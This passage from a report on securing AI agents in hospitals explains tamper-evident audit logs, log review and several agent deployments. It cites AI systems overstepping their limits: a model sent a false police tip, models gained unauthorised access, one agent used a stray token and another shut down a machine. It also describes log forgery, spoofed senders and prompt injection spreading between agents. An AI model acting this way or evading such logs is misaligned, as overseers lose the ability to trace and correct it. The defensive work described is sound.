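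The runtime should remove such details before it writes the entry. Tallam allows redaction only up to that point, because a written entry must not change and any correction has to be a new entry that refers to the old one. If a password gets into such a log, the hospital can't edit it out and has to change the password. When the hospital deletes stored text at the end of a retention period, Sharma and Shah recommend keeping evidence of the deletion.

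A log that contains only references to patient records can still reveal sensitive information. If an entry shows that an agent opened a psychiatric assessment for patient P-20881, anyone who can look up that number learns that the patient had one. The hospital therefore has to treat the log as protected health information, limit who can read it, and record each time someone does.

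## How is an audit log protected from the agent and put to use?

An agent that can edit its own audit log can erase the evidence of what it did, whether it is following a hidden instruction or only clearing out old files. A hospital can store the log where the agent can't change it and use cryptography to detect later changes, but these protections do little if nobody reads the log.

### Where to keep the log

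The simplest protection is to run a logging service under a separate account, `auditlog`, which owns the log file and its folder. The runtime sends each entry to the service over a local connection, and the service appends it to the file. The agent's commands run under `agent`, which can't write to the file or the folder, so they can't change existing entries. The runtime also needs its own account, or a hijacked command could send false entries over the same connection.

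An administrator can also make the file append-only with the Linux command `chattr +a`. The kernel then lets processes add to the end of the file but not overwrite, shorten, rename or delete it, even if they run as the file's owner. This protects old entries from a fault in the logging service. Root can remove the setting, so it won't stop an attacker who has taken over the whole computer.

A copy on another machine survives such a takeover if the agent's computer is allowed to add entries there but not delete them. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey say that a computer with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine should send it each entry as it is created. If the computer instead sends a batch every five minutes, an attacker can delete up to five minutes of entries before they are sent. The attacker can also stop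 sending entries, so the trusted machine should expect a short message at regular intervals, such as every minute, and alert somebody when none arrives.

The administrators of the trusted machine can still delete its copy of the log. Cryptography can't prevent deletion, as Schneier and Kelsey point out, but write-once media such as a recordable CD or a paper printout can. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Cloud companies now sell storage that prevents a file from being deleted before a set date. But many write-once products are ordinary disks with software that enforces the rule, so an insider with full privileges and physical access may be able to get around it.

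| Protection | Who can still erase old entries |
|---|---|
| Separate account for the log | The logging service and root |
| Append-only file | Root |
| Immediate copy on another machine | That machine's administrators |
| Storage that refuses deletion | Someone who can bypass the storage software or destroy the media |

For most hospitals, the biggest improvement is copying log entries to a separate computer immediately, because this protects the log even if the agent's own computer fails completely. The logging service, not the agent, should connect to that computer. Otherwise, the log becomes another way for data to leave the sandbox.

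### The hash chain

A log can also be tamper-evident, meaning that a later change is detectable even if nothing prevented it. The usual method is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{entry}_i)$$

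Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose values are 64 characters long in hexadecimal. The table uses a toy function that is easier to follow but useless for security. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. A forger tries to hide that the agent read the psychiatric assessment, document 1187, by replacing its number in the log with that of a harmless laboratory result, document 1204.

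| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the forger recalculates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read letter 1210 | 0 × 31 + 1210 = 1210, so **210** | **210** |
| 2. Read assessment 1187 (forged: result 1204) | 210 × 31 + 1187 = 7697, so **697** | 210 × 31 + 1204 = 7714, so **714** |
| 3. Wrote draft 1215 | 697 × 31 + 1215 = 22822, so **822** | 714 × 31 + 1215 = 23349, so **349** |
| 4. Sent email 1216 | 822 × 31 + 1216 = 26698, so **698** | 349 × 31 + 1216 = 12035, so **035** |

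If the forger changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who checks it will calculate 714 and find 697 in the log. If the forger also replaces 697 with 714, the mismatch moves to entry 3. But the formula contains no secret, so a forger who controls the whole file can recalculate every later hash, and the forged log will pass the check.

Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the forger deletes entry 4, the remaining hashes, 210, 697 and 822, are all still correct, and the record of the email is gone. A hash chain kept only on the agent's computer therefore reveals accidental changes and careless forgery, but not tampering by someone who has taken over the computer.

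### Keeping a hash somewhere else

Both forgeries fail if somebody outside the forger's control already has the latest hash and the number of entries. Suppose the logging service sends "4 entries, 698" to the hospital's compliance office. The altered log ends in 035, and the shortened log has only three entries, so neither matches the message. The message contains no patient data, so the hospital could publish it. A forger can still rewrite entries added after the last message, so an hourly message leaves up to an hour of entries exposed.

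*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a harder case, in which the attacker controls the logging computer from the beginning. The computer could show one version of the log to the hospital and another to a regulator, and each would look consistent. To catch this, the people who check the log have to compare the hashes they received, or the computer has to publish each hash where everyone sees the same one. At least one of the checkers must be honest. Under any design, tampering goes undetected if nobody checks the log.

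### Keys that the computer erases

Some computers can't send entries out continuously, such as a nurse's laptop on home visits. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, offer a method for these. It adds a message authentication code to each entry, a value that only someone with the right secret key can calculate. The computer changes the key after every entry:

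1. Before the log starts, the computer and a trusted machine agree on a secret key, $A_1$.
2. For entry $i$, the computer extends the hash chain and uses the key $A_i$ to calculate a code for the new hash.
3. It calculates the next key, $A_{i+1} = H(A_i)$, and permanently erases $A_i$.

Hash functions work in only one direction. An attacker who takes over after the fourth entry finds $A_5$ and can write entry 5, but can't work backwards to $A_2$, which is needed to produce a valid code for a changed entry 2. The trusted machine still has $A_1$, so it can calculate every key and check every code.

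An attacker could still delete entries 3 and 4 from the end of the log. The computer therefore writes a closing entry when it finishes a log, and the attacker can't forge one at an earlier point without the erased key. A missing closing entry is a possible sign of tampering, although a crash can also cause it.

The key must actually be erased. If an attacker breaks in after the computer has written an entry but before it has erased the key, that entry is unprotected. A backup or a saved copy of a virtual machine could also preserve an old key, which is easy to overlook when agents run in virtual machines that administrators routinely copy.

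The design also encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the entry's type, so the trusted machine can give a reviewer the keys for only some types. A hospital could let its technicians read error messages and reserve the entries about opened charts for its privacy officer. Even without being able to read the chart entries, the technicians could confirm that nobody had altered them.

Outsiders have to trust the machine that holds the first key, because anyone who knows that key can forge the whole log. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) object that the public can't verify such logs. Digital signatures avoid the problem, since anyone can check a signature without being able to make one, but they take more computing. A hospital that checks its own logs can use shared keys, but one that expects to defend its logs in court may prefer signatures.

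### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against a published hash is slow with a chain, because the checker needs everything recorded between the two. A Merkle tree shortens the proof. The computer hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, the root. If the hashes of four entries are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the root is

$$R = H(H(a,b),\,H(c,d))$$

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the computer supplies the entry and two hashes, $a$ and $H(c,d)$. The checker calculates $b$ from the entry, combines it with $a$, combines the result with $H(c,d)$, and compares the answer with the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

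Crosby and Wallach needed 3 kilobytes to prove that one event was present in a log of 80 million, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. With their version of the tree, an organisation can also prove that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. It can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others, which suits a hospital whose retention period has ended.

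The prototype is fast enough for the example hospital, since it added 1,750 events a second on one processor core. If each of the hospital's 120 daily summaries produced 200 entries, logging a whole day's entries would take about 14 seconds. The technique is also widely used. Nordberg (2014) notes in *Auditable logs?* that Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on it.

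A hash chain and a hash stored elsewhere are enough for a hospital to check its own log. A Merkle tree is useful when an outsider wants proof about one entry. For example, the hospital could use one to show a patient that an entry about their chart was in the log on a certain date, without revealing anyone else's entries.

### Missing and false entries

Cryptography protects an entry only after the computer has written it. If the runtime never records that a script opened 200 files, the chain is still valid without them. An attacker who takes over the runtime before the agent opens the psychiatric assessment can log that the agent opened a laboratory result instead. The false entry will pass every later check because nobody has altered it since it was written. Schneier and Kelsey concede that no security measure protects entries written after a takeover. The best defence is a second record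 from a component that the attacker doesn't control, such as the kernel's audit log or the record system's list of copied documents.

This makes a general promise of a secure log hard to assess. In *Toward Vibe Medicine*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a group of clinical agents whose tool calls, data access and recommendations go into an append-only store "with cryptographic guarantees". The system rightly records these independently of the agents, but "cryptographic guarantees" could mean a bare hash chain or something much stronger. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not systematically tested the system's safety mechanisms.

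### No log, no action

Many policies call logging mandatory. The word should mean that if the system can't record an action, the action doesn't happen. Otherwise an attacker can fill the disk or disconnect the log server and then work unobserved. For an outgoing email, the order would be:

1. The mail proxy sends the log server an entry with the recipient, the attachments and the task number.
2. The log server stores the entry and confirms it.
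3. The proxy sends the email.
4. The proxy logs the result.

If the proxy crashes before the last step, the log contains an intended email with no result, and an investigator has to assume the email may have been sent. If the proxy gets no confirmation in step 2, it refuses to send the email. The proxy's code has to enforce this rule, because a model instructed to follow it may not. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine even though the logging service had failed partway through its safety checks.

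It makes sense to wait for a remote confirmation at the few points where data or authority changes hands: when the launcher supplies the documents, when the credential proxy adds a key, and when a message leaves. Waiting each time any program opens a file would be far too slow. Linux's audit system has a stricter setting that halts the whole computer when the kernel can't record an event, but on a shared ward server that would also stop everybody else's work.

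Schneier and Kelsey faced a similar choice about how to start a log. In high-security uses, they would have the computer wait for the trusted machine's reply before logging anything. In other uses, they would let it carry out some actions while it waits.

A hospital can't apply the strict rule everywhere. A log server that is unavailable for 0.1% of the year is down for nearly nine hours, during which the example hospital would discharge about 44 patients. Their discharge summaries can wait, or the physicians can write them. But if an unconscious patient arrives and a physician asks an agent for the patient's allergies, a refusal could do more harm than an unrecorded read. HIPAA's Security Rule also requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary health information in an emergency.

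In an emergency, the physician should usually bypass the agent and open the chart directly in the record system, which has its own log. The agent can then refuse without anyone losing access to the allergy list. If staff have come to depend on the agent for speed, the hospital could allow a limited exception. The physician, not the agent, would declare the emergency, and the agent could then read that one patient's chart for an hour. Log entries would be stored on the local computer until the log server returned, and the agent still couldn't send out or delete anything. Every use of the exception should alert the privacy officer, because an attacker could break the logging to get the looser rules.

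### How long a problem can go unnoticed

A complete log can go unread for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unauthorised action by the company's models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, a model being tested on randomly chosen websites sent false information to a police department. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model submitted the form on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the company told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

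The evidence existed for most of that time. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, but it started with cybersecurity tests and left tests it considered lower-risk until last. That order was reasonable, but it meant that the kind of problem nobody expected took longest to find. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but a disclosed diagnosis would have been out of the hospital's control for the same 72 days.

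A delay this long also affects how long a hospital should keep its logs. OpenClaw keeps its runtime log for only a day, so it would have been gone long before anyone looked. In the US, HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the day the hospital would have known of it through reasonable diligence, so the 60-day limit for notifying patients can start before anyone has read the log.

### Finding the few entries that matter

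At 43,800 summaries a year, the example hospital can't have people read every log. It could have a reviewer read a random 1%, or 438 a year. If the agent behaves improperly in one task out of a hundred, the chance that the sample includes at least one such task is

$$1 - 0.99^{438} \approx 98.8\%$$

But if only ten tasks in the year are improper, the chance falls to about 10%. Random sampling works well for finding a common fault, such as a template that always includes too much, but it is likely to miss a rare theft.

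Alerts cover every task, but someone has to think of the rules beforehand. Useful rules for the discharge agent flag a refused attempt to open a file, a recipient the hospital has never used, and a gap in the log's sequence numbers. An alert that runs before an action can hold it for a person to decide, while one that runs on the previous night's log can only help people discover a problem sooner.

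The main drawback of alerts is false alarms. Suppose 44 of the year's tasks are improper, and an alert catches 90% of them but also goes off in 1% of proper tasks. The reviewer gets about 40 real alerts and 438 false ones, so only one in twelve is real. People who see that many false alarms tend to stop reading carefully.

A decoy record produces far fewer false alarms. The hospital creates a fictional patient whose chart no task needs, and any attempt to open it raises an alert. An agent limited to one real patient's folder should never try to open the decoy, so an attempt suggests either a failed limit or an agent searching for more access. A decoy credential works the same way. In the PocketOS incident, the agent found a working token in an unrelated file, and a fake token there could have raised an alarm when the agent tried it. Backup programs and search tools will open decoys too, so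 the hospital has to exempt them, and it must keep the fictional patient out of its bills and statistics. Decoys don't detect an agent that leaks the chart it was given.

The most promising check is to compare the log with the work the task should have involved. The steps in preparing a discharge summary are easier to predict than a physician's day. For each task, the patient should be on that day's discharge list, and the agent should open only documents about that patient, create one draft, and send one message with one attachment to the clinic named in the discharge plan. This comparison would have caught the email with 14 documents attached before it left the hospital, but it would have missed a sentence from the psychiatric assessment in an otherwise normal draft.

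### A measured search through agent logs

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how such reviews perform at scale. It describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and the agent found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident from January.

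The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude, which reviewed them in the second. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test, and nobody knows how many unknown ones the search missed. The earlier search had failed because it did not cover all the logs it should have, not because it misjudged a transcript. A hospital should therefore check that every task on its list has a log before it tries to improve how it reviews them.

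These figures come from a search for unauthorised access to outside computer systems, so they don't measure how often a reviewer would recognise improper access to a hospital chart. They do suggest that a hospital could use fast rules to select tasks and have a slower reader, either a person or an AI agent acting as an auditor, examine them. If the hospital's rules also selected 1.9% of tasks, the slower reader would have about 840 to examine a year, or two or three a day.

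## What has been built for hospitals and other holders of sensitive records?

Several organisations have combined accounts, sandboxes, narrowed files and logs into complete systems, but few have tested whether the limits hold. One group of researchers designed a hospital system around Linux accounts and tested only how well it finds documents. A health technology company runs nine agents with part of its planned protection in place. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan runs a sandboxed agent on its own server but has not yet connected it to patient records. The developers of a fourth system, for clinical research, attacked it and found that its log recorded the wrong agent as responsible.

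### A hospital design built on accounts and documents

*When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) replaces OpenClaw's broad permissions with limits that Linux enforces. Each role, such as patient, clinician or triage, has a separate agent process with its own account and namespace. The agent can read and write clinical documents and call skills from a library that the hospital has checked in advance. These skills include collecting vital signs and looking for missed doses. The runtime blocks outside connections and new code. Skills get laboratory and pharmacy data through purpose-built connectors.

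Agents never send each other messages. They communicate by adding pages to documents that other agents can read. For a patient who has gone home after an operation, the follow-up would work like this:

1. The patient's agent runs a skill that collects readings from a wearable sensor, and appends a daily summary to the patient's record.
2. A small program called the event broker notifies every agent that follows this document.
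3. The clinician's agent reads the recent summaries. If blood pressure has risen for five days in a row, it appends a follow-up request to the care plan.
4. The broker notifies a scheduling agent, which books an appointment.

Every write creates an event that records the document, the page, the writing agent's role and a version number, so an investigator can reconstruct the order of changes. An agent must create a lock folder for a patient before changing that patient's record, so that two agents can't change it at the same time. Linux lets only one process create a folder with a given name, so other agents wait until the first one removes the folder or its lock expires. An emergency alert is also a write, so the hospital would have to exempt it from this wait.

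The design's main strength is that an administrator can check the limits without understanding the model, because ordinary Linux tools show which account can open which file. But Yang and colleagues mostly describe what AppArmor, SELinux and seccomp could add and give no working configuration for them, so a hospital would have to write its own.

### Where the design conflicts with itself

Agents in this design are supposed to add new pages without changing earlier ones. But Yang and colleagues make the patient agents owners of the patient-record files and the clinician agents owners of the physicians' documents. A clinician's agent hijacked by a hidden instruction could use its ownership rights to replace yesterday's medication order instead of adding a new version. A document service under a separate account could own the files and accept only new pages. That would solve the problem, but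 it would add another program that has to work correctly.

A second conflict concerns the claim that agents interact with the world only by reading and writing files, so the system has no network stack to secure and no credentials to manage. Its skills connect to the laboratory system, the pharmacy database and wearable sensors, and one of them triggers the hospital's emergency alert. These connections need a network, and most need credentials. The model also needs a connection. Yang and colleagues tested the system with Kimi K2.5 through Alibaba Cloud, and a hospital that did the same would send the provider every page its agents read. The claim could hold for the agent process alone if the connectors and the link to the model ran under other accounts, but the hospital would still have to secure both.

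Hostile text can still spread between agents that communicate through documents. If a patient pastes a message with hidden instructions into a symptom log, the clinician's agent, which can write medication orders, later reads it. The audit log would help an investigator trace the instructions afterwards.

The index files could also disclose information. Each folder has a manifest, in which a model summarises every document in one sentence so that agents can decide what to open. A manifest that mentions an old psychiatric assessment reveals the assessment's existence, and perhaps its conclusion, even to agents that the kernel would block from opening it. The hospital would need a separate manifest for each set of permissions.

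One account for each role is also broad, since a ward physician's agent in the example hospital could reach all 600 inpatients' records.

Yang and colleagues say that Linux's file-auditing tools provide the complete audit trail of agents' actions that HIPAA requires. But they describe monitoring every write, so the hospital would also have to log reads. It would also have to add the person and the task to events that name only a role.

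### What the hospital design's test measured

Yang and colleagues tested how well an agent finds documents by reading manifests. They chose 100 patients with at least three admissions each from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. These patients had 6,991 documents in total. A model wrote 300 questions whose answers were in one document, in several documents from one admission, or in documents from several admissions.

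The strongest comparison system narrowed the search to the right admission if the question named one, then looked for passages similar in meaning to the question. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that were needed to answer the question, and recall is the share of needed documents that the system retrieved.

| Measure | Manifests | Search within admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, all questions | 0.779 | 0.352 |
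| Recall, all questions | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| Documents retrieved per question | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Recall, answer in one document | 0.870 | 0.960 |
| Recall, answer across admissions | 0.846 | 0.701 |

Part of the difference in precision arose because the search aimed for a fixed number of documents, so it returned 6.6 on average even when only one contained the answer. The manifests helped most with questions about a patient's longer history. Kimi K2.5 wrote the questions, chose the documents, wrote the answers and graded them, so the answer scores may be biased towards its own style of answering.

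Higher precision helps privacy somewhat because the agent sends the model fewer documents it doesn't need. But this depends on the model's behavior, and nothing in the test prevented it from opening more. On the 100 questions that spanned admissions, the agent retrieved 708 unneeded documents, including more than 60 for each of three questions. Ordinary code also selected the patient before the model began, so the test couldn't show whether the agent would stay within one patient's records. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results support claims about retrieval more strongly than claims about safety enforced by the operating system. The proposed accounts, namespaces and filters are reasonable but untested.

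### Nine agents at a health technology company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents already in use. It is an insider's account, as Maiti is vice president of trust at Commure, a health technology company, and calls the fleet "our own production deployment". The agents run on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine in Google's cloud, and use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Maiti lists agents for research and development, operations and security audits, with access to services such as GitHub and Slack. Maiti warns about agents that query patient databases but describes no case of one in this fleet doing so.

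OpenClaw is a risky foundation for such work. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), advises against using its open-source form in systems that handle sensitive data. By late April 2026, a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw, more than 10 of them critical. Limits outside OpenClaw are therefore important, and Maiti proposes four layers:

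1. gVisor separates each agent's commands from the host's kernel.
2. A credential proxy keeps passwords and keys away from the agent.
3. Network rules allow each agent to contact only listed destinations.
4. Labels and written rules tell the model which text to distrust.

According to the abstract, the company developed and deployed this architecture. But later in the paper, Maiti calls the first three layers part of "the current migration target" and says they would close gaps that remain on the virtual machines. The company had sent the fourth layer's written rules to all nine agents. Maiti considers this layer the most brittle of the four because it works only if the model follows the rules.

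The dated steps show how far the company had got. An image here is the template from which a virtual machine starts.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 February | First image, with no firewall or other hardening |
| 16 February | Second image, with a firewall against incoming connections and tighter permissions on credential files |
| 9 March | Third image, with logging of outgoing connections, filtering of website names and a multi-user setup |
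| 11 March | First audit of the whole fleet |
| No date given | Move to gVisor, credential proxies and lists of permitted destinations |

Maiti calls this a 90-day deployment, but the three images span 34 days and the audit came two days later. The paper is dated March 2026, and even a deployment that ran from the first image to the end of that month would have lasted 56 days.

The planned network rules also look unfinished. They let agents contact Anthropic's own service, but the fleet reaches Claude through Amazon's, so an agent restricted to the published list couldn't reach its model.

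gVisor's cost seems acceptable. Maiti reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds to open a network connection, which is tiny next to the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that a model takes to reply. Reading a file from start to finish takes about 20 to 40% longer, so a 10-second read would take 12 to 14 seconds. The paper doesn't explain how anyone measured this, and the main fleet had not yet moved to gVisor, so the figures are a rough guide for planning.

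### Exposed keys and untested defences

The fleet audit is the paper's best evidence because it reports specific faults. One agent's shell settings file held 12 keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. On two machines, any account could read the OpenClaw settings file that stored the agent's credentials. A third machine had another exposed Amazon key. Maiti rates these four findings as high severity and says the company fixed them all the same day. Four medium findings, about credentials scattered through working folders, were still open. The audit found these faults two days after the third hardened image, so hardening the machines had not removed keys already on them.

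The same-day fix may also have been incomplete. The company deleted the keys from the settings files but saved backups of those files, which would still contain the keys. Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys, and deleting them wouldn't stop a program that had already copied one from using it.

Maiti also compares the four layers with the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, claiming in the abstract that they cover all eleven but in the conclusion that they cover nine. One of those nine is a case of useful cooperation that needed no defence, so eight harmful cases have a direct defence. Maiti reached these numbers by matching each case to a layer, without repeating the attacks.

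Some of the matches between defenses and case studies are doubtful. In the first case study, the agent Ash wiped its own email setup. Maiti proposes gVisor, but a sandbox that contains the email setup doesn't stop the agent inside from deleting it. For disclosed emails, Maiti relies on network rules and warning labels, but Ash sent the emails in reply to someone it was allowed to write to. The match for the libellous broadcast is better, since blocking email would have stopped the agent from emailing it. An operations agent could still post the same accusation on Slack, which its allowlist permits.

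### The AI auditor

The auditor that found the keys is itself an OpenClaw agent called Tony. It can log in to all nine machines, search them for exposed credentials, correct file permissions and compare settings between machines. It can also change how Google's cloud logs activity.

This makes Tony the most valuable agent for an attacker to take over. Its job is to read files that other agents can write. If a hostile document took over one of the other eight agents, that agent could leave instructions for Tony in its own working folder, and the attack could spread from one machine to all nine.

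Maiti recognises the danger and describes three safeguards. Tony's cloud account has limited rights, only Tony's own account can read its credentials, and Google's Admin Activity log records Tony's actions in a form Tony can't alter. The log is useful but covers only changes to cloud resources, such as a new permission or a deleted machine. If Tony logs in to a machine and prints a file of passwords, no entry appears in that log.

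An ordinary script could have made the four serious findings without a language model, by listing the files that every account may read and searching them for text that looks like a key. Hidden instructions can't change what such a script does. Maiti suggests non-agent scanners and separate systems for scanning and repair as future work, but they would be a better starting point. The scanner could run on each machine with read-only access and report the location of a key without copying it, and a person could approve each repair. A model could then help explain the reports without access to the machines.

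### LLENS, an agent inside a closed hospital network

Hokkaido University Hospital doesn't allow patient data to leave its internal network, so it couldn't use a cloud model. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs both the agent and the model on one server there. The model, Kimi K2.6, has about a trillion parameters and uses eight graphics processors. It scored 480 out of 500 on the 2026 Japanese medical licensing examination, 13 points below the best cloud models on the public leaderboard. The hospital kept its text away from a model provider with only a small loss in examination performance, but it needed expensive hardware.

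Staff use LLENS through a web page, where they can attach a file and ask for a chart, a completed form or a comparison with the hospital's manuals. The agent runs its code in a sandbox made with nsjail, a tool that starts programs inside Linux namespaces and can add seccomp filters and resource limits. Code in the sandbox can't contact the internet or the rest of the hospital network, except through interfaces the developers prepared. It also can't download software, so the developers preinstalled the usual packages for statistics, plotting and office documents.

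Each user has a separate workspace, and other users' workspaces aren't visible in the sandbox. The agent can read the hospital's manuals, fee schedules and clinical guidelines but can't change them. The server controls which tools each group of staff may use, and the conversation record lists the tools the agent called.

Enda and colleagues accept that the model may follow instructions hidden in an attachment, but they say it could then change only the user's conversation and workspace, and any shared folders the user can write to. The shared folders are a risk because LLENS lets staff save a successful procedure as a "recipe" for colleagues to reuse. Hidden instructions in one physician's attachment could add a false dose limit to a department's recipe, and every colleague who ran it would get the error. The hospital could make shared folders read-only during ordinary tasks and have a person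 publish each recipe.

The workspace also persists after a task ends. If a clinician attached the records of three discharged patients a day and never deleted them, the workspace would hold about 750 patients' records after 250 working days. An agent that followed hidden instructions in the next attachment could access all of them. If each task had its own folder, deleted at the end, the agent could access only one patient's records.

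LLENS moved to the hospital's network on 14 September 2026 and has run there since. The published tests took place on the same server before the move, using hospital documents and synthetic patient data. On 180 questions about the documents, LLENS was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the same model given only the results of one search. In 12 of 13 trial tasks, it used the expected tools in all four runs. These results show that a confined agent can still do useful work. None of the tests attacked the sandbox, so they don't measure how well it contains the agent. The model and everyone's workspaces are on one server, and nsjail shares that server's kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose all of them.

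LLENS is not yet connected to the electronic health record. Staff export the data they need and attach it, which is slow but means that a person selects every record the agent receives. Enda and colleagues plan to connect the agent directly to the record database, so that a physician can name a patient and the model can fetch the notes. That would save time, but it would also let the agent access far more records. Before making the connection, the hospital will need the database to limit each task to the chosen patient's records.

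### A clinical research system that its developers attacked

In *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) test their system, Connexin, by attacking it. The other clinical systems lack this kind of test. Connexin is for research projects in which one agent might select patients and another check the result. Each agent runs in its own container on its own network. All messages go through a relay, a program that checks whether the sender may use the message's route and logs each decision. Connexin had passed its developers' own checks before the attacks began.

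They then tested what an attacker could do after taking control of one agent, the worker. They ran each scripted attack 100 times from inside the worker's container. The five attacks on containment, such as connecting directly to another agent, all failed. Six other attacks succeeded every time. The worker could send messages as the reviewer, resend an old message, read another component's messages, mark them as handled so that they went unprocessed, read the whole log, and reach the internet.

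The false log entries are the most serious result for a hospital. The relay took the sender's name from the message itself, so all 100 forged messages appeared in the log under the reviewer's name. An investigator would have blamed the wrong agent, and a hash chain would not have revealed the error.

The repair took about 80 lines of code. Each agent received its own secret token, which the relay used to identify the sender and record the right agent in the log. Agents could then read only their own messages, and their networks had no route to the internet. All the attacks failed against the new version, as did a twelfth that used no token. The relay's delay for a small message rose by only 0.24 milliseconds, from 0.29 to 0.53.

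Alzahrani and Alaskar ran twelve kinds of scripted attack 100 times each. The repetition mainly shows that the results are reliable, so the 1,200 runs are evidence about only twelve kinds of attack. They designed both the attacks and the repair, used no language model, and did not try to break out of a container.

The same fault could affect Yang and colleagues' hospital design, whose events record the role of the agent that wrote each page. If the agent supplies the role, it can supply a false one. On a single Linux machine, the document service could instead use the kernel to identify the account at the other end of a local connection. This would use the design's existing separate accounts and require no tokens.

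### Agents with logins at a bank

Banks have similar problems with identity and records, and some have used agents in daily work for longer. BNY, a large American bank, has nearly 140 "digital employees", according to Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*. Each is a group of agents with its own login, an employee number and a human supervisor. The first one for payments had a deliberately narrow task. It read an address on an international payment, identified the country, and submitted a correction for a person to review. Checks that had taken five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds.

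A separate login helps show which digital employee did something, but it doesn't narrow that employee's access. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that BNY's chief executive said the login and email let a digital employee operate "as a human would inside the environment". A human's access usually covers a whole job. BNY does divide access to data by team, according to Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025). In Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, the bank's head of applied AI says that the bank can audit every action and logs the reason for it. These accounts come from the bank, a supplier and an analyst firm that worked with the bank, and none includes a security test.

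*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) is a more critical first-hand account. The three work for a consultancy and helped deploy agents that check the identity of consumer credit applicants. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, while staff had previously needed several days. An earlier stage extracted the required fields from applicants' documents and reduced the personal information in those fields, so the model didn't receive the original documents. This left less room for hidden instructions, although a hostile value in one field could still get through.

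The access limits were much weaker. The institution's identity system could assign rights to employees with defined jobs, but it had no procedure for an agent with one short task. Staff therefore gave the agents service accounts with far more access than any task needed, and reviewers later found permissions that nobody could justify. The agents' logs recorded tool calls, but auditors couldn't match the calls to individual applicants' cases. US lending law requires a lender to give an applicant the actual reasons for a refusal, so the gap in the logs was a legal problem even without an attack.

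Internal auditors found the problem with the logs by trying to use them. Before relying on an agent, a hospital could do the same by asking someone to reconstruct from the logs which documents the agent read for one finished discharge summary and where it sent them. The credit study doesn't name the institution, so outsiders can't check its account. But the consultants had little to gain from reporting failures in their own project, which makes their account more believable than a general assurance that everything is auditable.

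### Keeping the records away from the agent

Some organisations avoid much of the problem by never giving the agent the sensitive data. The payments company Stripe runs coding agents on cloud machines that have no access to its live systems or the internet, according to Stripe's *Minions*. This isolation lets the agents work without asking permission for each command. The approach suits programming because an agent can write payment software without seeing customers' payments.

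*A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (2026) extends the idea to data analysis. The model prepares an analysis from the structure of a dataset, such as its column names. Ordinary software then runs the analysis on the private rows without calling the model, and the results and error messages stay private too. A hospital could count readmissions by ward this way. The user can still reveal private information by describing a result in the next request. Like GAAP, the method doesn't suit discharge summaries.

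Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, uses AI agents for customer support. According to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), it removes or masks names and sensitive financial details before using conversations as datasets, and it sends as little data as possible to outside models. Staff access to the conversation logs depends on their role, expires after a set time and is recorded. Hospitals could apply similar rules to agent transcripts.

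### How strong is the evidence for each design?

The table separates measures in use from those that are only proposed. The last column is about whether the limits hold, not whether the agents do useful work.

| System | Accounts and isolation | Limits on data and network | Audit log | Evidence that the limits hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' hospital design | Proposed: an account and namespace for each role | Proposed: documents by role, and no direct connections | Proposed: a record of every write | Very weak: argument only, since the test measured retrieval |
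| Maiti's nine agents | In use: a virtual machine for each agent. Planned: gVisor | In use: filtering of website names. Planned: credential proxies and permitted destinations | In use: cloud and network logs | Weak: an insider's audit found exposed keys, and nobody repeated the attacks |
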